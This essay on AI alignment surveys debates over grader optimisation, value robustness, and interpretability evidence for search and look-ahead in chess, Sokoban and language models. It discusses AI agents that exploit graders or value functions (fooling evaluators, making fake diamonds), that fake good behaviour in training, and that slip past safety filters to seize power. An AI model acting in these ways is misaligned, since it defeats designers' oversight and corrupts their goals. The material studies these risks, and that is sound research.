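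In his thought experiment, a mother whose son is getting into trouble at school can alter the boy's mind in one of two ways. The result is either "evaluation-child", who wants to do whatever his mother would rate as working hard and behaving well, or "value-child", who wants to work hard and behave well. At first the two act alike. But evaluation-child chooses his plans by consulting a mental model of his mother, and she has a crush on the gym teacher, so the model rates plans that take him near the gym slightly too high. As he gets better at modelling her, he works a little less and spends more time around the gym. Much later, as a superhuman intellect, he finds that scribbling certain symbols on a blackboard with his head tilted at 63 degrees makes the model give a rating of ten million instead of the usual eight or nine. Value-child could discover the same trick, but he has no reason to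 use it, because scribbling symbols isn't hard work.

Turner attributes the problem to the design rather than the difficulty of the goal. Even a grader for moving a single strawberry would fail if a powerful enough actor searched for ways to fool it. He was about 95% confident that nobody will train a grader that is secure against an actor of similar intelligence, and about 90% confident even if the grader is somewhat smarter. These are personal estimates, though the failed attempts to patch KataGo lend them some support.

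### Imperfect values that are good enough

Turner describes a value as a shard, meaning an influence on decisions that operates in certain situations. A liking for candy might consist of thousands of small rules. One makes a person reach for candy they can see, another sets "get candy" as a goal when the person is hungry and candy is available, and another makes the person salivate at the word. Someone who lost the last rule would still like candy. Similarly, a student who cares slightly more about grades and one who cares slightly more about learning will probably both do well at school, although the second may forget a quiz because of a good physics book. Values like these needn't produce a number, and if they don't, a planner has nothing to maximise.

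On this view, errors matter only in the situations an agent gets into, and a reflective agent has some control over its situations. Let $V(x)$ be the agent's evaluation of doing $x$, and let $p$ be a deceptive plan for which $V(p)$ would be enormous if the agent worked through it in detail. Working through $p$ is an action, and the agent evaluates that action first. If it predicts that studying $p$ will leave it with a false belief and no diamonds, then $V(\text{study } p)$ is low and the agent never computes $V(p)$. Turner's example is a plan that involves simulating a hostile superintelligence, which then talks the agent into approving the plan.

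This protects against traps that the agent can recognise in advance, but not against an outcome that the agent's values fully accept and its designers would reject.

Turner also sketched a diamond-seeking planner in code. It starts with a plan to do nothing, samples five possible changes from a generative model, adopts the first one that raises the predicted number of diamonds, and repeats. A researcher who read the sketch objected that it looked like an actor and a grader again. Turner admitted that he had no definition that cleanly separated the two kinds of agent, but pointed to what the generative model had learned from. A model that learned from successes at making diamonds will suggest ways of making diamonds, while one that learned from successes at raising a grader's output will suggest ways of fooling the grader.

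Like quantilizing actions one at a time, sampling only five changes at a time gives little protection over a whole plan, because the increases in probability multiply. Over twenty rounds, a particular series of changes can become up to $5^{20}$, or about 95 trillion, times as likely as under the generative model alone. The planner is therefore safe only if that model hardly ever generates steps towards an error.

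### The diamond and its cheap fake

In the 2023 exchange, the person who had blamed the planning module (the answerer) debated an objector with views close to Turner's. They argued over an agent that has learned to want diamonds but whose value function also accepts a fake, which the answerer called a Liemond. Fakes are much easier to make than diamonds, so the agent can get a far higher score from them.

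The answerer assumed that a highly capable agent contains a general optimiser that looks for ways to raise its value score. Making the agent reflective doesn't help. Suppose it is deciding whether to think next about simulating hostile superintelligences, researching diamonds or researching fakes. It rejects the simulation as dangerous, then chooses to research fakes because it could make vastly more of them than diamonds. It hasn't deceived itself, since by its own values the fakes are as good as diamonds.

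The objector saw a general optimiser as a tool that takes a goal as input. People use theirs to plan a route to a bar or to get a promotion, and seldom to maximise their own sense of satisfaction. The agent would likewise use its planner to find ways to get diamonds. Its value function is a forecast of reward, which the agent can use without making it a goal. In training, the agent got rewards after thinking about how diamonds form and where to find them, and never after thinking about loopholes in its concept of a diamond. Fakes come from a different process, so the agent won't make them by accident while making diamonds. The objector also expected each real diamond to strengthen the habits that had led to it.

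The answerer replied with examples of human originality. Someone who values saving lives might decide that a person uploaded into a pleasant computer simulation is still alive, and so start helping people freeze their heads for later uploading. Nothing in the helper's past rewarded this idea. Nikola Tesla had never seen a three-phase motor when he thought of one. An agent that only repeated what had worked before would be easier to make safe, but it wouldn't be very intelligent. The objector agreed that a smart agent could think of making fakes, but denied that it would particularly want to.

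The uploading example favours the answerer on one point, because the person arrives at a strange plan by asking an ordinary question, how to save more lives, without looking for a flaw in their own values. An agent could therefore find a loophole even if training never rewarded the search for loopholes. But the example doesn't show that this is likely, since many people value saving lives and few of them freeze people's heads.

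They also disagreed about what training does to the planner. The answerer argued that if the value function can't tell diamonds from fakes, the preference for diamonds must lie in a set of plans that the planner won't consider. The answerer called these restrictions patches and saw no reason to expect them to hold up better in new situations than the value function. If 995 of 1,000 routes to the fake were blocked, the answerer said, an optimiser would still look for the other five. The objector replied that the optimiser isn't looking for fakes, and that every planner has to ignore most possible plans to get anything done.

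The answerer also described how gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the networks, might preserve a tendency to seek exploits. Suppose the agent finds a new exploit every 100 training steps, and human feedback takes 50 steps to correct the value function. Until the correction takes effect, the agent's habit of trying strange things gets stronger. After that, the habit stops getting stronger, but nothing weakens it, because the correction was made to the value function. The objector expected the habit to lose influence because the habit of making diamonds would keep getting stronger. The numbers were illustrative, and neither person tested the idea.

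In a second example, neither side expected an agent that wants a million dollars to tamper with its own mind so that it believes it has the money. When the agent evaluates that plan beforehand, the future it predicts contains no money. But it could also plan to print counterfeit notes, and it would rate that plan highly if its value function scored counterfeits as highly as real money. The objector found this odd because the world model would have to represent counterfeiting while the value function ignored it, even though both would normally have access to the same information. That is a reasonable point, but if no training example ever separated real notes from counterfeits, training did not determine how the value function would treat the difference, even with access to that information.

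### Four designs for an agent

By this stage each side suspected that the other had a different machine in mind, so they began to discuss particular designs.

| Design | How it chooses an action | Where the two sides stood |
|---|---|---|
| Tree search over a value function | Simulates futures and takes the action whose results the value function rates highest | Both accepted that it optimises its value function |
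| Sampling histories by $\exp(U/T)$ | Draws a whole future, favouring high utility, and takes the action in it | Both said that the utility function must be robust |
| Actor-critic | Runs a policy that a learned value function helped to train | Disputed |
| Plain policy gradient | Runs a policy that learned from rewards alone | The objector saw no need for robust values; the answerer still saw ways for it to go wrong, but expected it to learn too slowly to matter |

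The agent in the original answer uses tree search. The objector accepted that such an agent optimises its value function, but added that something has to propose the actions the search evaluates. How far the agent can exploit an error in that function then depends partly on those proposals.

The answerer's second design has no separate proposer. It assigns a probability to every complete history $h$ of the future, including the agent's own action:

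$$P(h) = \frac{e^{U(h)/T}}{\sum_{h'} e^{U(h')/T}}$$

Here $U(h)$ is the history's utility, and $T$ is a temperature that controls how strongly the agent prefers high utility. (Reinforcement learning pushes language models towards a distribution of similar form, weighted by the original model's probabilities.) Suppose histories with real diamonds have utility 10, histories with fakes have utility 20, and there are a million diamond histories for every fake one. At $T = 1$, each fake history is $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, times as likely as each diamond history, so the agent ends up with fakes about 2% of the time. At $T = 0.5$, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million, so the agent ends up with fakes 99.8% of the time.

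The objector agreed that this agent needs a robust utility function, but considered the agent a bad model of planning. To compute the sum, it would need the utility of every possible history, and the number of histories grows exponentially. The answerer replied that efficient methods exist for some world models, such as those whose variables form a tree of dependencies, and that a neural network might learn to approximate the rest. The objector still thought any agent that comes close to considering all plans is impractical and foreseeably fragile.

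Actor-critic methods train two networks. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a learned value function. In the common version, after the actor takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches state $s'$, the critic's estimates give the advantage

$$A = r + \gamma v(s') - v(s),$$

which measures how much better things went than expected. If the critic valued the old state at 5 and values the new one at 8, with no reward in between and $\gamma = 1$, then $A = 3$, and training makes the action more likely. Once training ends, the actor can run without the critic.

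The objector considers this decisive. The critic's scores shaped the actor during training, but the actor doesn't use them to choose actions. The critic might give an absurdly high value to a state that the agent never reached in training, but the actor would have learned nothing from that value.

The answerer expected the actor to learn the critic's preferences. If the critic overvalues blue diamonds, training will reward the actor more for getting blue ones, and the actor will probably develop some internal sensitivity to blueness. If it is capable and has a bucket of blue paint, it may start painting diamonds. An actor trained perfectly against its critic would do whatever the critic rates highest. Real actors fall short of that, but the answerer saw no reason to expect their shortcomings to cancel the critic's errors.

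This argument fits some versions of actor-critic better than others. In the version above, the actor learns only from actions it has tried. In another version, training passes the slope of the critic's score, $\nabla_a Q(s,a)$, directly to the actor, where $Q(s,a)$ is the critic's score for action $a$ in state $s$. The slope shows how to change the action to raise the score, including in directions the actor hasn't tried, so it carries more information about the critic's mistakes.

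A plain policy gradient has no critic. Training makes actions more likely if high rewards followed them and less likely if low rewards did. The answerer thought that such an agent could still be misaligned, but that this method is too poor at working out which actions deserved credit to produce a very powerful agent. That judgement is dated, because DeepSeek trained R1, a reasoning model released in January 2025, with a policy-gradient method that uses no learned critic.

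### Whether instilled values also have to be right

Even if Turner is right about value-child, the mother still has to raise a child like him. The researcher who had questioned Turner's code asked why her efforts wouldn't instead produce a boy who values doing difficult things. Such a boy would enrol in harder and harder courses, and his grades would fall.

The same researcher argued that the conflict Turner found inside a grader optimiser reappears between an agent and its designers. An agent that values diamonds will look for more efficient ways to make them, and may find a process that saves energy but leaves impurities. The agent and its designers may disagree about whether the result is still a diamond, because their concepts of a diamond differ. From the designers' point of view, the search for efficiency has then become a search for errors in the values they instilled.

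A defender of Turner's position answered that grader optimisation requires designers to build both an actor that pursues the grade and a grader that no such actor can fool. With values, they only need an agent whose decisions really depend on diamonds. The researcher thought this counted one difficulty twice, because both tasks are hard for the same reason: people can't accurately judge the plans that a powerful model produces. A method for solving this might make either design safe. By the end, the defender still found values more promising but agreed that this wasn't obvious. The researcher leaned slightly towards graders, because a designer who hasn't decided what to want can build a grader that favours working that out first.

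Another commenter thought that Turner's argument applied only to simple graders that never change. A grader made of a billion remembered patterns, each with its own score, could lose a few and still work as well, as a liking for candy could. It could also give lower scores to plans that seem underhanded, and it could keep learning. After talking to this commenter, Turner clarified in December 2022 that he meant agents whose main or only aim is the grader's output, not every agent that contains a grader. This narrower claim is easier to defend, but it is unclear how many realistic planners it covers.

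Another reader accepted value-child but doubted that he would stay that way. If he were sent to a tropical island with an indulgent grandmother and recorded lessons, most of his habits of hard work would no longer apply. To keep working, he would have to adopt "work hard" as an explicit goal and plan for it. This reader expected very capable agents to turn all their values into explicit goals eventually, and a planner can maximise an explicit goal. Turner's answer to such worries is that an agent that cares about diamonds will avoid changing itself in ways it expects to lead to fewer diamonds. Again, this covers only the mistakes that the agent foresees.

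### Rejecting bad actions

A closely related question is how human-like an AI's motivations must be for it to be safe. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who was about to join the AI developer Anthropic, takes this up in an essay responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that training gives AIs a messy set of alien drives that will lead to catastrophe. Carlsmith concedes that if an AI optimises hard enough for long-term goals that are slightly wrong, the result is likely to be worthless to people. But he thinks developers should build AIs that follow instructions and reject opportunities to seize power, rather than AIs whose long-term goals they would be happy to see optimised that hard. He thinks the AIs' motives for rejecting power can be somewhat off.

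Carlsmith compares recognising cats in unfamiliar photographs with creating the most cat-like image possible. He suspects that recognition can tolerate a less accurate concept of a cat, because nothing pushes the concept to its extreme. Image classifiers do fairly well on new photographs even though adversarial examples fool them. Carlsmith thinks that rejecting dangerous actions resembles recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then decides on other grounds, rather than looking for the most honest action available.

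To test how precise an AI's values must be to keep it safe, Carlsmith imagines one AI that cares about honesty and another that cares about "schmonesty", a slightly different concept that led to the same behaviour throughout training. If honesty keeps the first AI from seizing power, the second may be just as safe, as long as the two concepts also lead to the same behaviour in the dangerous situations it actually meets. People's ideas of honesty also differ at the edges, yet they still trust each other. Carlsmith notes that there are arguments that values are fragile under extreme optimisation, but he has seen no similar argument that a small error in an AI's criteria for rejecting actions would probably lead it to seize power.

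However, an AI that applies such a filter may also be searching for something else, such as profit. Suppose a tenth of its possible plans are illegal, these are the most profitable, and its filter catches 99% of them. If it considers only one plan, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the plan is illegal and passes. If it compares 1,000 plans and takes the most profitable one that passes, it picks an illegal plan about 63% of the time. A learned safety filter has the same weakness under best-of-$n$ selection.

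Carlsmith recognises this problem, which the AI safety literature calls the nearest unblocked neighbour because an optimiser barred from one route to a goal takes the closest one still open. He also warns that the aversion to bad actions has to be strong enough to outweigh the goal without making the AI too cautious to be useful, and that an AI could fake good behaviour in training. He is optimistic mainly about AIs of intermediate ability, whose environment gives them few opportunities to seize power. For AIs smarter than people, he calls it extremely dangerous to rely on alien drives to turn down such opportunities.

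### What would decide the matter for a given agent

Step 3 holds as written for an agent that considers every plan, or nearly every plan. Other agents need values that are right about the plans they are likely to consider, and how demanding that is depends on the agent.

The most direct test is to alter the value function after training. If engineers raise the score it gives some odd outcome and the agent immediately starts pursuing that outcome, the agent is choosing by the score. An agent that uses tree search would do this whenever its policy proposed the necessary actions, while an actor that runs without its critic would behave as before.

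If the agent does choose by a score, the next step is to measure what it proposes. Engineers could put the diamond agent in a setting where it can make fakes and count how often it proposes making them, before any proposal is scored. As with the one-in-a-million disaster, how often a fake comes up depends on that rate and on how many proposals the agent compares. Handing the agent a fake would test only its value function, and both sides in the dispute already expected it to accept the fake.

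Telling two motives apart requires a setting that differs from training, where both can produce the same behaviour. An agent that has always found a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level might be heading for the coin or for the right-hand end. Moving the coin shows which one it was heading for. It also matters whether the agent keeps learning after release. If it does, a fake that it comes across without searching can earn a high score and strengthen the behaviour that led to it.

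During training, an actor may learn to estimate the critic's output, and it may use that estimate to compare possible actions. Altering the critic afterwards would not change this estimate, so engineers would have to look for it inside the actor's network.

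## What counts as search inside a trained network

An actor trained against a critic might compare possible actions internally even though it has no planning module. Language models might likewise search without a built-in planning component, which casts doubt on step 4 of the argument, where the lack of such a component is taken to show that they don't search. A network's design fixes how many layers it has and how they connect, but training sets the millions or billions of parameters that determine what it computes. An image classifier, for example, learns to recognise cats without anyone writing a routine for it. Step 4 is therefore a claim about trained networks, and testing it requires a definition of search.

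### Three definitions

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) gives the most literal definition of search, as a procedure that generates several complete or partial plans, evaluates their predicted outcomes and selects the plan with the highest value. The paper distinguishes search from having a plan, which is a sequence of future actions. A network can have a plan without having considered any alternatives.

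A second, behavioural definition is that a system searches if it acts as though it were comparing options, especially in situations unlike its training. In the earlier two-move task, a value network overrated the outcome B2, so tree search played B. A second network trained to copy the tree search's choices would also play B, but without comparing anything. It would repeat the error that the search found but couldn't find new ones. If engineers then corrected the value of B2, the tree search would switch to A and the copy would keep playing B.

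People who define search differently can easily misunderstand each other. Two participants in an online discussion disagreed about AlphaZero's policy network, which learns to match the results of a tree search. One thought it was probably the clearest example of search in any current system. The other expected that it doesn't search, but thought it might still go wrong in unfamiliar situations much as a search would. They eventually attributed their disagreement to different definitions.

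The third definition also requires an explicit objective. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) calls a system an optimizer if it searches internally for options that score highly on an objective it represents explicitly. A network that compared two lines of play using a jumble of rules of thumb would satisfy the literal definition but perhaps not this one. This definition helps when asking whether a trained system has a goal of its own. Step 2 of the argument doesn't require an explicit objective, because any score that decides between options can be wrong, even one spread over thousands of small rules.

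### A ladder of four conditions

An experiment usually establishes only part of search, and the parts can be arranged as a series of steps. The tests below work on a network's activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a piece of information from these numbers.

| Rung | Condition | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Representation | The network represents later outcomes | A probe can read them, and does much worse on an untrained network |
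| 2. Influence | These representations affect the present choice | Altering them changes the choice in the predicted way |
| 3. Alternatives | The network represents several incompatible courses of action for one decision | Researchers can find and alter each of them separately |
| 4. Selection | The network scores the alternatives, and its choice follows the scores | Altering only the score of one alternative changes the choice |

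Look-ahead means reaching rung 2. A successful probe isn't enough to show this, because a network can hold information it doesn't use. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that probes could detect a coming rhyme at the line break in large language models from three families, but only one of the models tested relied on that information there.

Step 2 needs rung 4, because a search can exploit an error in the score only if it chooses by the score. A network that represents only the future it is already heading for never considers an overrated alternative. If it represents several futures but takes whichever was most common in training, an absurdly high value for one of them makes no difference. Even at rung 4, a network that compares only a few options would seldom choose a very rare disaster, as with best-of-$n$ selection.

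### A chess program without tree search

Strong play isn't evidence that a network searches, in any sense of the word. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) took positions from 10 million human chess games and had Stockfish, which relies on search, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. They used these 15.3 billion estimates to train transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict a move's chance of winning from the position.

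The largest network, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, which is grandmaster level, and 2299 against other programs. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles. Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions had appeared in the training data, so memorisation can't explain the result.

This program does no tree search, but it does choose by score. It runs the network once for each legal move, about 30 times in an average position, and plays the move with the highest predicted value. That is a search one move deep, and it takes place in the code around the network. (Ruoss and colleagues also let the program consult Stockfish when its top five moves all looked winning, because it tended to drift between winning plans without finishing any of them.)

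Ruoss and colleagues also trained a version to name Stockfish's best move directly, without looping over the legal moves to score each one. Among small networks of 9 million parameters, this version solved 65.7% of the test puzzles, while the version that scores every move solved 83.3%. Much of the gap seems to come from the amount of training data, because each position supplies one best move but a score for every legal move.

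Networks with 8 or more layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, compared with 55% or less for networks of the same size with 2 or 4 layers. This could be because the network searches across its layers, or because it needs many layers to recognise complicated patterns. Ruoss and colleagues didn't alter anything inside the network to find out which. Their study therefore doesn't show which rung the network itself is on, although the program that scores every move is on rung 4.

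### Look-ahead in Leela

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is an open-source chess program built like AlphaZero. Leela's policy network can play well without tree search. It treats each of the 64 squares as a language model treats a token, so information about a move tends to be in the activations of the squares involved. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) used this to look for future moves in the game.

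They collected about 22,500 puzzles that the policy network solved and a weaker version of it didn't. Each solution runs for at least three moves, counting the opponent's reply as the second. Jenner and colleagues then applied activation patching, which works as follows:

1. Run the network on the puzzle.
2. Run it on a slightly altered position, with one piece added, removed or moved, chosen so that the network's preferred move changes a lot and the weaker network's output changes little.
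3. Run the puzzle again, but with the activations of one square at one layer copied from the altered position.
4. Measure how far the log odds of the correct first move, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, have fallen.

Patching the square where the third move would land, at layer 10, lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to cut a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive of the other squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to cut 50% to 37%. Those other squares exclude the altered square and the first move's destination, which naturally matter.

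They also found part of the path the information takes. Attention heads move information between positions, and one head often carries it from the third move's square back to the first move's. Setting one number in this head to zero, out of about 1.5 million such numbers in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. A probe predicted the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on an untrained copy of the network.

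This puts Leela's policy network on rung 2, at least in difficult tactical positions that it gets right. Jenner and colleagues didn't test whether the network compares different lines of play.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) examined this using 609 puzzles in which the network was split about evenly between two good first moves, which begin lines A and B. Patching the square of B's third move often raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. The network therefore seems to represent both lines, and each affects the choice, which is rung 3.

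If weakening the first move of line B strengthens the first move of line A, that isn't clear evidence that the network selects between the lines. The probabilities of all the moves must add up to one, so this would happen even if the network never compared where the lines lead. Cruz also found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move, though the signal was weak by then, and concedes that these results can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

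The best evidence on selection comes from puzzles that the network gets wrong. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the network would have played had it stopped after each layer. They found 8,648 puzzles in which an earlier layer had the right move but the final output replaced it with another. Look-ahead was working normally in these puzzles. Patching the third move's square and zeroing the same number in the attention head both had much the same effects as before, though somewhat smaller.

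Like AlphaZero's, Leela's network outputs a value as well as a policy. Sandmann and colleagues compared its value estimates for the positions after the correct move and after the move the network preferred. In 97.0% of these puzzles, it rated the correct move higher, so its choice didn't follow the only score that researchers know it can compute. The policy doesn't have those two estimates when it chooses, since each requires another run of the network on a new position. It might still use some other internal score.

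A bias toward safe moves apparently overrode the look-ahead. About 87% of the puzzles require a sacrifice, and the network usually chose a quiet move instead. When Sandmann and colleagues shifted the activations at layer 13 to reduce the weight on the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles it had been getting wrong. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change gained 519 solutions and lost 129.

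The network's training doesn't require this caution, since a tree search of the kind it learns from spent 93.1% of its visits on the correct move in these puzzles. Learning from a search produced both real look-ahead and rules of thumb that sometimes override it. These rules might offer some protection, because a rule that overrides a correct calculation could also override one that relies on an error in the values, though Sandmann and colleagues didn't test that.

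### Plans in a network that learned Sokoban from rewards

Since Leela learned from tree search, its look-ahead could partly copy that search. Agents that play Sokoban learned without tree search. In this puzzle game the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so one careless push can make the level unsolvable.

In 2019, Guez and colleagues introduced a network for the game that has no world model and learns from rewards by an actor-critic method. Its three layers run three times before each move, and it keeps a memory from one move to the next.

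Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, count an agent as planning if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained probes to read, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which a box would next leave it. Together, these directions trace routes across the board.

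To test whether the agent uses the routes its network represents, the researchers built levels with a short route and a longer one. Without intervention, the agent took the short route. The researchers then changed the activations so that the network represented the longer route, and the agent usually followed it.

Taufeeque and colleagues ran a similar test in 2024 on ordinary hard levels, and their probe could predict the boxes' movements about 50 steps ahead. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues found, without using probes, that particular channels of the network's memory store the routes directly. For example, one channel might hold a number for every square, where a high number means that a box on that square will move right.

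| Study | What the researchers altered | How often the agent did as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Bush and colleagues | Agent's route, in specially built levels | 90% to 99%, depending on the layer (random changes: 28% to 34%) |
| Bush and colleagues | Box's route, in specially built levels | 56% to 81% (random changes: 4% to 32%) |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of a box, by probe | 49%, or 82.5% if success with any of three other directions counts |
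| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2024 | Direction of the agent, by probe | 7%, or 21% on the same looser count |
| Taufeeque and colleagues, 2025 | Box and agent channels, directly | 88%, on the looser count |

These results put the network firmly on rung 2. The lower figures for the agent's direction are unsurprising, because where the boxes go largely determines where the agent has to walk.

The evidence on alternatives and selection is less clear. Bush and colleagues give examples in which the network seems to plan an obvious route, drop it because it is blocked, and plan a longer one. That looks like evaluation, but they don't support it with an intervention. In 2024 Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each plan and found none. They concluded, with low confidence, that the network doesn't search and instead keeps improving a single plan.

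Their later work describes how the improvement happens. Some of the network's weights extend a route one square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights pass back along the route, erasing its last few steps so another route can take over. Where two pieces of route conflict, the one with the stronger activation suppresses the other. Taufeeque and colleagues used this mechanism to get an agent trained on 10 × 10 boards to solve a 40 × 40 level, by making the route-extending weights 1.4 times as large.

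Conflicting pieces of route that exist side by side are alternatives, so they are evidence for rung 3, even if the network never holds two complete plans at once. Whether the network reaches rung 4 depends on what counts as a score. The stronger piece wins, and a blocked route gets weaker, so strength carries some information about whether a route will work. But the same number both stores the route and determines its strength, so nobody can run the test for selection, which is to change the score while leaving the option unchanged. The competition also doesn't appear to use a learned value function, so it is unclear how an error in one would affect it.

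### Whether training favours inner search

Training can evidently produce look-ahead that nobody designed. It is harder to say whether training also tends to produce selection by score.

People who expect trained networks to learn search often argue that search is compact. A short procedure for comparing plans, together with a goal, can replace a very long list of rules about what to do in each situation. A training process biased toward simple programs should therefore produce search.

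Sceptics answer that ordinary training does little to reward compactness. Designers choose the size of a network in advance, and leaving parameters unused has no benefit. Computation is the scarcer resource, because an input passes through a fixed number of layers. With about 30 legal moves per position, chess has some 27,000 sequences of three moves, and Leela's policy network has 15 layers to choose a move. Rules that lead straight from a position to a good move may be a better use of those layers than a procedure that examines the sequences.

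One sceptic suggested that trained networks might work more like hierarchical control, in which general routines set targets for more specific ones, which correct deviations as they occur. The sceptic cited AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, as a very strong player that probably doesn't evaluate many possibilities before it acts.

An opponent replied that search is too useful to do without. The opponent argued that people invented the steam engine without breeding generations of slightly better steam-engine builders, and that a bundle of heuristics couldn't have done that. The sceptic thought culture explained more, since people succeed by imitating each other and accumulating knowledge. Both explanations may be right, but the example is weak evidence about what happens inside a single run of a network, because an engineer can spend months on a design and write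 down intermediate results, while Leela's policy network gets one pass through its layers for each move.

A network can search without examining every option. The Sokoban agent, for example, extends several routes in parallel without listing all the possible ones. The agent also learned during training to get more computation when it could. Taufeeque and colleagues (2024) found that it often walks in circles before committing itself, and that its plan changes 60% faster while circling. Forcing it to wait for six steps at the start of a level raised its success rate by 4.7%.

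The same study partly supports the sceptics. As training went on, extra thinking time helped more on hard levels but less on medium ones. A plausible reading is that the network learned to solve the medium levels quickly but still needed to work out the hard ones. If so, training favours planning only where quicker methods fail, and how often that happens depends on the task.

Chess and Sokoban may favour look-ahead unusually strongly, because a single wrong move can ruin everything that follows. Jenner and colleagues raise this caveat about chess. In next-token training, a wrong prediction has no such later consequences, but predicting the next line of a proof can still require working out where the proof is going. The game networks show that a network can learn to look ahead without a built-in planning module, but how close a language model comes to full search is a separate question.

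## Evidence of look-ahead in language models

In principle, a model that only predicts the next token can account for everything that might come after it. This follows from the rules of probability and requires no search. Experiments, most of them from 2025 and 2026, test whether real language models do this. They examine text that a model produces without written reasoning, so any planning has to happen inside the network.

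### How a token's score can include the future

*Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models* (Blondel, Sander et al., 2025) compares two ways of assigning probabilities to text. A next-token predictor scores one token at a time. An energy-based model gives each complete response $y$ a score $R(y)$ and makes its probability proportional to $e^{R(y)}$. The energy-based model looks ahead by definition, because it scores only whole responses. But it is very hard to sample from, since computing a single probability requires summing $e^{R(y)}$ over every possible response.

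Blondel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of model match one to one. Split the score of a response into a score $r(s, y)$ for each token $y$, where $s$ is the text before it. (Any score can be split like this, if necessary by putting all of it on the last token.) The matching next-token score $q$ is then

$$q(s,y) = r(s,y) + V(s \oplus y), \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_{j} e^{q(s,j)}$$

where $s \oplus y$ is the text with $y$ added to it. If $y$ ends the response, nothing follows and the $V$ term drops out. The predictor gives token $y$ the probability $e^{q(s,y)-V(s)}$.

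This is a special case of the soft Bellman equation from reinforcement learning. The ordinary Bellman equation sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best option afterwards. In the soft version, every later option counts, with better ones counting for more, so $V$ is called the soft value.

Take sequences of three tokens, each either A or B. A sequence scores 2 if it contains at least two As and 0 otherwise, and the whole score arrives with the third token. Since $e^2$ is 7.39 and $e^0$ is 1, one can fill in the soft values from the end backwards:

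| Text so far | Completions that score 2 | Sum of $e^R$ over all completions | Soft value $V$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 2 of 2 | 14.78 | 2.69 |
| AB | 1 of 2 | 8.39 | 2.13 |
| BA | 1 of 2 | 8.39 | 2.13 |
| BB | 0 of 2 | 2.00 | 0.69 |
| A | 3 of 4 | 23.17 | 3.14 |
| B | 1 of 4 | 10.39 | 2.34 |

The first token has no reward of its own, but its next-token score is 3.14 if it is A and 2.34 if it is B. These scores give A probability 0.69 and B probability 0.31. The later tokens' probabilities are calculated the same way. The predictor produces ABA with probability 0.69 × 0.36 × 0.88 = 0.22, and the energy-based model gives the same probability directly by dividing 7.39 by the total of 33.56.

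Filling in this table meant going through all eight sequences, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 there are about $10^{94}$ possible responses of 20 tokens. A predictor is trained on example sequences instead. Since 69% of them start with A, its loss is lowest when it gives A a probability of 0.69. It doesn't need to go through every sequence, because the frequencies in the data already contain the sum over futures. Blondel and colleagues proved that fitting a predictor and fitting an energy-based model to the same data lead to the same minimum loss, provided that both can represent any function. They confirmed this with models small enough to compute the sums exactly.

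A predictor that has learned these probabilities still behaves differently from a planner that looks for the best sequence. Both A and B can lead to a sequence worth 2, so the planner would rank them equally. The predictor starts with A more often because more good sequences begin with it, but it still starts with B 31% of the time.

The equation also does not show that a network contains a value function. Adding the same constant to the scores of all the tokens that could follow a given text changes $V$ but leaves the tokens' probabilities unchanged. With the right constant for each text, $V$ is zero everywhere, each score is just the logarithm of a probability, and the term for the future disappears, while the predictor behaves exactly as before. Researchers therefore have to look inside a network to find out whether anything in it represents the future.

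Real networks may also fall well short of the ideal. As Blondel and colleagues point out, the network has to work out the effect of all possible continuations from the preceding text alone, and their equivalence result does not account for errors made in training. They prove that if every next-token score is within $\epsilon$ of the ideal, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions over responses is at most $2T\epsilon$, where $T$ is the maximum length. For 20 tokens and errors of up to 0.1, this bound is 4, which allows large differences.

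The score $R$ can also come from a reward rather than from human text. Suppose developers train a model for reward and penalise it for moving away from a reference model. The ideal result gives each response a probability proportional to $p_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{R(y)}$, where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model's probability and $R$ is the reward, scaled by the strength of the penalty. The ideal next-token scores then sum over possible continuations weighted by reward, including any that a reward model overrates. The reward model's errors could therefore affect the first token of a response without any search at run time.

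### Why reading a future word is not enough

Researchers can often read something about upcoming text from a model's activations. In *ParaScopes*, Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) took the activations of Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model from Meta, at the break between two paragraphs and put them into a copy of the model with an otherwise empty prompt. They then scored the copy's text for similarity to the paragraph that the original model wrote next. The copy's text averaged 0.43, compared with 0.20 for text from an empty prompt, 0.50 for text from a copy given the first five tokens of the real paragraph, and 0.82 for a fresh attempt with the full context. A decoder they trained for the purpose reached 0.55. The activations at the break therefore reveal about as much of the next paragraph as its first five tokens would.

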